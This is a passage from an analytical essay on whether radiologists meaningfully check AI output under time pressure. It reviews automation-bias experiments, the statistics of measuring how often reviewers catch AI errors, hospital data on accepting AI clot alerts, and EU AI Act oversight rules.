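Taking longer can also produce false positives. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, found that readers looked longest at spots they wrongly reported as nodules. Ambiguous spots attract a longer look, so the extra time may not have caused the mistakes. But in English breast screening, readers were slowest and recalled the most women at the start of a session, without finding significantly more cancers.

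### Small cuts and large ones

Halving a radiologist's reading time on a complex scan will probably cause more misses. The only direct test is small, but its result agrees with eye-tracking evidence on how radiologists search images. Cutting reading time by a quarter to a third seems to do little harm when experienced mammogram readers choose where to save the time. Nobody has shown that the same is true for CT, or when radiologists have to read faster to meet a target.

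There is no good evidence on whether cutting reading time by 5 or 10% leads radiologists to miss more. An experiment would need about 3,800 readings at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in major misses from 10% to 12%. The experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues had 60.

A small cut in documentation time can take away much of the time a radiologist spends searching the image. The radiologist with a target of 175 X-rays a day was 16 seconds short on each one, or 10% of the documentation time. If all 16 seconds come out of a 30-second look at the image, the radiologist loses more than half of the search time.

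## Relying on the AI's output when time is short

A radiologist with only half the usual search time can make up for some of the lost time by looking mainly where the AI has placed marks and stopping early where it has placed none. The argument's fourth premise is that radiologists do this more under time pressure.

### Bias, trust and neglect

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls commission errors and omission errors. A commission error means accepting a wrong output, such as reporting a pneumothorax because the software has outlined a fold of skin. An omission error means missing something because the AI did not flag it, such as glancing at an unmarked X-ray and signing "no pneumothorax" when there is one.

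Following the AI is not always a sign of bias. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, define bias by how much weight a radiologist gives the AI. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = *d* × log(odds from own reading) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. When both weights are 1, the formula gives the right answer, provided the AI's term does not double-count what the radiologist has already seen. Automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect means *b* is smaller.

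Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's output is six times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient doesn't. If the radiologist gives both the reading and the AI's evidence their proper weight of 1, the estimate rises to 60%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, the estimate rises to only 38%, and with double weight it rises to 90%.

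Even a radiologist who gives a good AI tool exactly the weight it deserves will sometimes accept its errors. Ignoring the tool would avoid those errors but also lose its help. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting information from such tools. An experiment that looks only at cases where the AI is wrong can therefore show that radiologists follow it, but not that they trust it too much overall.

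### Wrong answers from an AI

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes the best-known early experiment on radiologists' reliance on AI. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, and showed them a suggested category for each one. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI, but there was no AI. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

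*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop in accuracy within each group overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help radiologists got from correct ones.

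AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI, but the researchers had secretly moved 30% of its recommendations by one category. In this experiment, forming an opinion first did little to protect the radiologists from the altered advice. They followed it in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% when they saw it after an initial reading.

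Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. But the readings with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice. The test also included far more AI errors than a deployed tool would make.

### Ten readers and 60 mammograms

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI product without altering its output. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the AI, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

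The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them. It missed the cancer in 14 and placed false marks on 14 mammograms from women without cancer. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers without AI and five or six with it. The same people read the same images both times, so the difficulty of these cancers can't explain the fall.

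On the 14 mammograms with false marks, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader correctly passed five or six of them instead of three. The experiment found a large increase in omission errors but no sign of more commission errors.

As with errors in a draft report, a false mark may be easier to catch than a missing one. The readers may also have relied on the AI's scores when they rejected its marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the AI placed three false marks on a normal mammogram, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. A low score may have reassured them, correctly in this case.

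The readings with AI always came second, so a change in the readers between sessions could also explain the results. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did on these 28 cases. They should also have found fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, but the abstract does not report that result. An experiment in which half the readers started with AI could have separated the effect of AI from the effect of session order.

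The mix of cases also makes 39% a poor estimate of what would happen in a screening programme. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening, and the AI was wrong almost half the time. Readers who notice so many errors might trust the AI less than they would at work. But Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare, as cancer is in screening. The readers also had little previous experience with AI, according to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026).

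Eye movements changed only slightly. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer with AI in a 30-second reading. On mammograms with false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and the passage from the paper that Hall quotes report them for the false marks.

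A difference of one fixation seems too small to explain why readers found about half as many of these cancers. That fixation might have been the one on the cancer, but readers may also have looked at a suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The average fixation rate does not show where readers looked, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Reading times increased with the number of marks, from a median of 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more. The researchers recommend that companies adjust their software to miss fewer cancers without adding marks. That is difficult because lowering a tool's threshold for marking an area usually produces more marks. A department that wants fewer omission errors might have to accept slower readings.

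### Better readings with AI

Changes in where radiologists look can also accompany better accuracy. In the eye-tracking experiment by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI. They looked at actual lesions for an average of 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, while reading time hardly changed.

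The area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure of overall accuracy is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal mammogram. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although neither change was statistically significant.

These figures cover all 150 mammograms, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they don't conflict with the large fall in the British experiment. If an AI misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers drops by 32 percentage points, that drop lowers their sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points. A gain of 3.6 points on the cancers the AI catches would make up for it. Radiologists could therefore find more cancers overall while becoming much worse at finding the ones the AI misses.

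In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. Gommers considers the risk from wrong output relatively low because the software performs about as well as radiologists. That similar performance is a good reason to expect a net benefit, but it doesn't mean that radiologists still check the software independently.

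The timing of the marks may also matter. In Gommers and colleagues' experiment, radiologists turned the marks on during the reading. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses earlier experiments in which people relied more on marks that were visible from the start than on marks that appeared after an initial decision. Pesapane's results suggest that showing the AI's output after an initial decision protects radiologists less when the AI proposes a category for the whole case.

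### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists paid too little attention to AI on average. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without the AI's estimated probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

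The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but not far enough, which is called automation neglect. They also treated the AI's output as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they were looking at. If the AI and the radiologist both find a shadow suspicious for the same reason, the second opinion adds less than it seems to. The AI's estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the data, also reports automation neglect.

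This is strong evidence against the idea that radiologists defer to any software they are given. But it is weak evidence about how they behave when their queue is growing, because the experiment had no time limits and radiologists spent about as long on each case with AI as without it. Most worked through companies that paid them per case, which gave them some reason to hurry, but the researchers also offered some of them a bonus for accuracy. The AI gave probabilities for particular diseases, whereas a radiologist can simply accept a marked image or a draft report.

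### When another look is worth the time

Time pressure could increase reliance even among radiologists who judge the AI perfectly, because it raises the cost of checking. Suppose a radiologist has taken a first look at a chest X-ray on which the AI has marked nothing. Searching further is worthwhile only if

(chance that the AI missed something) × (chance that more searching finds it) × (harm from missing it) > cost of the extra time

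Agarwal and colleagues use a related calculation to decide whether a case should go to a radiologist, the AI or both. They add the expected harm from errors to the cost of the radiologist's time and choose the option with the lowest total.

The table applies the rule to spending ten more seconds searching for a pneumothorax. The numbers are invented, and all harms and effort are measured in radiologist time so that they can be compared.

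| | No queue | 30 studies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI missed a pneumothorax | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that ten more seconds would find it | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Harm from missing it | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Expected benefit of searching | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Cost of searching | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Search further? | Yes | No |

When the queue is full, spending ten extra seconds searching this X-ray also delays the 30 studies behind it. If 15 seconds of a patient's waiting count as one second of the radiologist's time, these delays add 20 seconds to the ten spent searching. At that rate, the extra search stops being worthwhile once more than 12 studies are waiting. The AI's accuracy and the radiologist's opinion of it are the same in both columns.

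Relying more on the AI when the queue is long can therefore be a sensible way to divide limited time, but it removes a check. If a department's radiologists skipped the extra search on 100,000 unmarked X-rays a year, they would save about 278 hours and miss about 50 pneumothoraces that the search would have found.

Greater accuracy also makes checking less worthwhile. If a new version of the software missed half as many cases, the expected benefit of the extra search would fall to nine seconds, and the search would not be worthwhile even without a queue.

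Radiologists' use of the rule could also be biased, because they seldom learn what the AI has missed. If they assume it misses one pneumothorax in every 3,000 unmarked X-rays when the true figure is one in 1,000, they will treat the search as worth six seconds instead of 18 and stop too early, even on a quiet day. Targets can have a similar effect, because radiologists bear the consequences of falling behind, while patients bear much of the harm from a missed finding.

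A careful radiologist would also apply the rule differently to different patients. For the patient with sudden chest pain, the chance of a pneumothorax on an unmarked X-ray might be one in 100. The expected benefit of searching would then be three minutes, far more than the 30 seconds lost by searching with a full queue. A radiologist who habitually moves on from every unmarked X-ray would miss that difference between patients.

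### Experiments with a countdown

The closest medical experiment on time pressure comes from pathology. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image.

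| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 |
| Weight given to the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = copied) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers changed to match wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 |

An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of genetic test. People gave the AI more weight under time pressure, a statistically significant difference. But wrong advice did not overturn correct answers any more often. With so few cases, the data would also be compatible with a rise from 7% to about 11%. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so people must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice.

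The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the average error in the overturned cases was 8.4 points larger. But the errors varied so much that a difference of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance. Estimates made with AI under time pressure were more accurate on average than those made with neither AI nor a time limit, although practice may have helped, since the estimates with AI always came second.

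Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same experiment to study cases where the expert and the AI were both wrong. Experts followed the AI more closely when its error resembled their own, which suggests that a wrong second opinion can reinforce a mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall.

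A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the time pressure of a busy day. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that real deadlines come from the number of specimens, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with a full worklist can spend longer on a difficult case and make up the time on easier ones.

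In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found a larger effect among members of the public. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, with advice from an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers.

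When people saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, they followed poor advice 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, the rate rose less with timers, from 36% to 44%. Some of the poor advice was for medicines that would work but were not the best choice, so following it was not always a serious mistake.

Hurrying also reduced accuracy less among people who saw the AI's advice at the start. Their accuracy fell from 77% to 74%, compared with a fall from 66% to 51% among people with no AI. The extra reliance therefore did little damage to average accuracy, though people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

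In the smaller experiment, the same 159 people worked both with and without timers, and the timers made no significant difference to how often they followed poor advice. One reason may be that people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after the timers were removed. If radiologists do the same, they might check the AI's output less on a quiet day after months of heavy workloads.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. They usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider.

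These results make more sense if people under pressure tend to do whatever is quickest, which is to accept advice that is there from the start and ignore advice that arrives after they have decided. Pressure should therefore increase reliance when a radiologist opens a study and finds a finished draft, but a radiologist who has to open a separate window to see the AI's result might skip it on a busy shift.

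None of these timed experiments tested radiologists. Sokolovskaya and colleagues did make radiologists read twice as fast, but without AI. The mammography experiments gave radiologists wrong AI output but didn't vary the time available. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that, in live use at one hospital system, radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive results as their monthly volumes rose, but growing familiarity with the tool could also explain this.

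A direct test would give the same radiologists light and heavy worklists that included some wrong AI output, and compare how often they followed it. If that rate rose from 35% with the light worklist to 45% with the heavy one, researchers would need about 370 readings with wrong output at each workload, or 37 from each of ten radiologists, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the AI were wrong on 5% of studies, each radiologist would have to read about 740 studies at each workload. Including more AI errors would greatly reduce that number, but radiologists might then learn to distrust the tool.

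## What makes a signed review substantive

A review is substantive if the radiologist would probably have corrected the report had the AI output been wrong. Radiologists who sometimes follow wrong output can still meet this standard, provided they correct most of the AI's mistakes.

Suppose the draft for the patient with sudden chest pain correctly mentions a small pneumothorax, and the radiologist signs it unchanged. The review was still substantive if the same radiologist, given the same X-ray and the same queue but a draft that read "no pneumothorax", would probably have found the pneumothorax and rewritten the sentence.

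Asking whether a radiologist would catch an imagined mistake is a useful test of a review only if the tool might really make that mistake. Almost anyone would notice a draft chest X-ray report that described a broken ankle, but they might still not notice that a draft had left out a pneumothorax. A review can also be substantive for one kind of error but not another, since a radiologist may reliably delete false findings but overlook omissions.

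### Long, independent or documented

Even a long review may not be substantive if the radiologist is concentrating on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that most radiologists overlooked an image of a gorilla in a chest CT scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

An independent review can fail too. A trainee might read the X-ray before seeing the draft, miss the pneumothorax, and then sign a draft that also misses it. But a radiologist who reads the draft first can still correct it by comparing each sentence with the image and then looking for anything the draft left out.

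Documentation is the easiest evidence of a substantive review to inspect, and the weakest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether people supervise an AI effectively. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button, or researchers could watch reviewers at work and count how often they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The checklist takes little effort, but a department could satisfy every item and still have reviewers who detect no errors.

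### What the reviewer needs

For a substantive review, a radiologist needs enough time to search for what the AI may have left out, access to both current and earlier images, and the skill to recognise abnormalities without the AI's help. A supervisor who sees only the text might notice that the findings contradict the conclusion, but could not tell that the text omits a pneumothorax.

Finally, radiologists must be free to disagree with the AI's draft. Software that made the draft hard to change would prevent this, but smaller obstacles matter too. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not justify the change.

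Sterz and colleagues propose, more generally, that anyone who oversees an AI needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The first two roughly cover time, images, skill and freedom to disagree. The last two matter because a radiologist who has all of these might still be too exhausted to concentrate, or might mainly want to clear the worklist. Sterz and colleagues also warn of a conflict when the same person uses an AI to make decisions and oversees it, as radiologists normally do.

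### Why agreement says so little

Departments can easily count how often radiologists agree with the AI. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each sign 1,000 studies, 30 of which the AI gets wrong.

| | Wrong outputs corrected (of 30) | Right outputs rejected (of 970) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half the errors | 15 | 0 | 98.5% |
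| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 1 | 29 | 97% |

Only three percentage points separate the perfect checker from the rubber stamp, and the reviewer who rejects outputs at random has the same score as the perfect one. In general,

agreement = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *r*

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *r* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. A department that knows only the agreement rate cannot work out the catch rate from it.

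The Dutch data protection authority nevertheless recommends counting rejections as a starting point, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Its advice concerns decisions about people under EU data protection law, not radiology in particular. The count can help detect uncritical acceptance. If an AI is wrong on about 3% of studies and a radiologist has accepted its last 1,000 outputs, about 30 of those were probably wrong. But a 3% rejection rate doesn't show that the radiologist rejected the right outputs.

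### Measuring the catch rate

To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. They can alter an AI's output, as Dratsch and Pesapane did, or collect exams that a real tool got wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, and half of the scans had at least one false AI finding. A larger experiment of this kind could show whether radiologists miss more AI errors when they read faster.

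Anyone who uses planted errors to test how well radiologists review reports also has to decide which errors count. In *RadMatch* (2026), a paper on evaluating radiology reports, four radiologists looked for errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when there were one or two, 2.7 when there were three or four, and 4.2 when there were five to seven. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant. A catch rate for all errors could therefore look poor because radiologists ignore trivial ones, or look good because they correct trivial ones and miss a tumour. These radiologists were also specifically looking for errors, so their results may not show how many they would catch while trying to finish a queue of reports.

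Some errors are too subtle for anyone to catch, so the catch rate needs a baseline. The best baseline is how well the same readers do on the same images without AI. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, for example, readers missed some cancers even without AI, so only the additional misses with AI suggest harm.

A department would need about 96 known errors to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If the AI is wrong on 3% of studies, finding that many errors means establishing the correct answer for about 3,200 studies. The department could reduce the work by mixing old studies with known answers into the worklist and showing a wrong AI output on some of them, which would put no current patient at risk. But each of those studies takes reading time, and radiologists who expect tests may check more carefully than usual. Langer and colleagues add that a department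 might have to repeat such tests after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where its results are unclear.

### Clot scans in one hospital system

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected clots in the lung arteries, using reports that 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024. They had no independent record of which scans showed clots. Eight sites in one American hospital system introduced the same AI tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool flagged a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. Otherwise, it showed a grey indicator and left the scan where it was.

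The radiologist and the AI agreed on 96.7% of the 53,880 scans with results from both. On 1.7% of scans only the AI found a clot, and on 1.6% only the radiologist did. A perfect reviewer would produce about the same results with an AI that is right 97% of the time, but a careless reviewer could also produce them with a less accurate AI.

On average, radiologists accepted 84% of the AI's results when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They rejected 2–3% of the negative results throughout.

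### Learning or deference

Radiologists might have rejected fewer alerts because they had learned that the AI was usually right, or because they had stopped checking. The two explanations have opposite implications for patients, and which is correct depends on how many alerts were false. The table shows what must have happened to every 100 alerts in two hypothetical cases.

| | If 12 alerts are false | If 30 alerts are false |
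|---|---|---|
| First year: 30 rejected | At least 18 real clots dismissed | Possibly no mistakes |
| By year two: 12 rejected | Possibly no mistakes | At least 18 false alerts accepted |

If 12 alerts in 100 were false, radiologists had been too sceptical at first and the change may have saved lives, because more than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die. If 30 were false, radiologists ended up wrongly diagnosing at least 18 patients in every 100, who probably then received blood thinners they did not need.

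Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used later scans to look for evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject AI alerts. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan was read with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected an alert on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 65% of the second scans, and both found one on 31%. This slightly favours the radiologists, but the percentages imply a group of only 26 patients. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans, and patients who return within a month are not typical. A panel of specialists could give a better answer by re-reading a random sample of alerts from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report.

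The number of diagnoses doesn't settle the matter either. Radiologists found clots on 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% with it, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which is enough to hide a change of one or two points. Accepting more alerts should also increase diagnoses whether the alerts are right or wrong.

If radiologists deferred more to AI when tired, they might reject fewer of its alerts at night. They rejected 18.5% of alerts during the day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also did not measure queue length on each shift.

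Some radiologists rejected half of the alerts and others almost none, even after five years. Women accepted 88% on average and men 82%, while experience made no clear difference. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them. At the overall alert rate, those scans would have produced about 32 alerts, or fewer than one per radiologist.

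### Hovering over alerts

The software also recorded when a radiologist moved the pointer over an alert to see the suspicious image. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Alerts hovered over | Agreement when the AI found a clot | Agreement when it found none |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% | 97.2% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% | 96.0% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
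| 44.5% | 80.8% | 96.5% |

Radiologists who hovered least and those who hovered most agreed with the AI equally often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the second examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. They describe the radiologists in between as a possible "sweet spot".

The radiologists in that group may have accepted more true alerts or more false ones, so their higher agreement is not evidence of better reading. Hovering is also a poor measure of checking, because a radiologist can ignore the preview and examine the whole scan. The log records every hover as lasting exactly one minute, so it can't be used to tell how long anyone looked at the preview.

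### Why these scans can't show throughput

The average time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as stable reading speed, but the interval includes the wait for the scanner and for a radiologist. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reading a similar scan takes about 12 minutes. If radiologists had cut that to six minutes, the average interval would have fallen by less than 3%, so reading time could have changed a lot with little effect on the average.

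Over the same period, the average number of clot scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, counting only months in which the radiologist read at least one. The researchers mention faster work as a possible reason, along with staff changes and the general growth in scanning. The number of radiologists who signed these scans fell from 309 to 187, so the hospitals may have concentrated the work among fewer people. Total scans rose by 16%, but monthly volume grew much faster, because the period before the AI lasted about seven years at the first sites and the period with it about five.

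Even a doubling would be weak evidence about total throughput, because ten scans are a small part of a radiologist's month. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends a threshold of 12,000 examinations a year, or 1,000 a month, according to *Towards equity*, a paper on South African radiology. At that rate, 10.4 scans would be about 1% of the month's examinations. In *Estimating the productivity of radiologists in Brazil*, radiologists reported an average of 26 studies per six-hour shift, so ten scans would be less than half a shift's work. Five additional clot scans at 12 minutes each take an hour a month, and a radiologist could read them and still read fewer studies overall.

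The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year were almost level, at 11.7% and 11.8% of patients, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is more than chance would easily explain. The AI may not be the cause, because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. For the same reasons, the mortality figures can't show that radiologists were still checking the AI properly.

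### Hard cases

Suppose a radiologist takes 16 seconds, the median in the German screening programme, to read a mammogram that the AI has tagged as normal, and the woman has no cancer. Neither the correct report nor the short reading time shows whether the review was substantive. Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when a factory supervisor hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured someone. An expert's quick look can also be effective oversight if it would have caught the kind of cancer that the AI tends to tag as normal. To find out, researchers would have to show radiologists such cancers with the tag attached, among many normal mammograms, and let them read at their usual pace.

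Suppose a careful radiologist spends five minutes on a chest X-ray, compares every sentence of the draft with the image and corrects two of them. The draft omits a pneumothorax, and the radiologist misses it too, because checking the sentences kept their attention elsewhere. If this would be the usual result, the review is substantive for false statements but not for omissions. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar effect, anchoring, in which people who have seen a system's answer mainly notice information that fits it. Asking people to form their own opinion before they see the answer seems to help in some settings, although they like the system less when they have to.

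In a third case, a hurried radiologist signs a correct draft without looking at the image. The patient gets the right report, but there was no review, because the radiologist would have signed a wrong draft just as readily. Luck can also make a review look good when the AI is wrong. A radiologist who dismisses every mark to save time will catch all the false ones, but would also have dismissed a real pneumothorax. Corrections have to depend on what the image shows, so a department should measure how often radiologists reject correct outputs as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

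### Is there a minimum time?

Departments could in principle derive a minimum reading time from a target catch rate. On the illustrative search curve used earlier, finding 80% of abnormalities takes 32 seconds, or 18 seconds if half of all abnormalities are obvious at first glance.

A good AI tool will already have marked most of the obvious abnormalities, so the ones it misses will tend to be harder to see. The time a radiologist needs to catch 80% of those misses may then be closer to 32 seconds than 18, even though most studies need less attention than before.

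To set a real minimum reading time, researchers would have to measure how often radiologists catch AI errors at several reading speeds, separately for each type of study and probably for readers with different levels of experience. Testing four speeds with 96 known errors at each would require 384 errors for a single type of study. The result would apply only to errors made by the AI tool tested.

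Existing workload figures imply an average time per report but don't show whether that time is enough. In large Chinese hospitals, senior radiologists review more than 100 reports a day, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Over eight hours, that leaves less than five minutes per report, even if they do nothing else. Five minutes may be more than enough for a normal chest X-ray but far too little for a complicated CT scan. The EU has no standard way to measure radiologists' workload, according to *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, and hospitals that calculate it locally often choose methods that make their workload or income look larger.

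A fixed minimum time would also be easy to satisfy without checking anything, since a radiologist could leave the study open while answering emails. It is more useful for ruling reviews out, because a longer logged time shows only that a proper review was possible. If a radiologist signed a CT scan two seconds after first opening it, the log is enough to show that the review was not substantive, even without a catch rate.

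### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The article doesn't specify how long a review should take. Lawmakers did prescribe a procedure for certain biometric identifications, which two people must verify separately, but they set no such rule for medical images.

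The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, because a radiologist with ten seconds per scan can't use their training. But the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, and a hospital could cite this to defend a high daily target. The Dutch data protection authority addresses time more directly in its work on automated decisions. Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming* reports that the authority names time constraints as something that can affect the outcome of a human review.

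Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the AI system's logs for at least six months. Those logs might help show what the AI displayed and when, depending on what the system records. But a cancer missed in breast screening may not come to light for two years, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them before anyone wanted to examine the review.

These duties do not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), and they may change before then. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply by default. Under this proposal, the oversight duties would apply to radiology AI only if the Commission adopted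 a further act to impose them. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision of the device laws in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

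## Whether being answerable for the report protects attention

The EU's oversight duties do not yet apply to radiology AI, so for now patients depend largely on the radiologist's accountability for the report. The argument's fifth premise is that accountability does not stop hurried radiologists from relying on the AI. The opposing view is that people who must answer for an error will check carefully to avoid one. That works only if radiologists expect their errors to be found and blamed on them, they have time to check more closely, and closer checking is the easiest way to avoid blame.

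### Errors that never come to light

Radiologists never learn about many of their errors. The rough calculation for Northwestern gave one correction for every 30 faulty reports, and a cancer missed at screening may take two years to appear.

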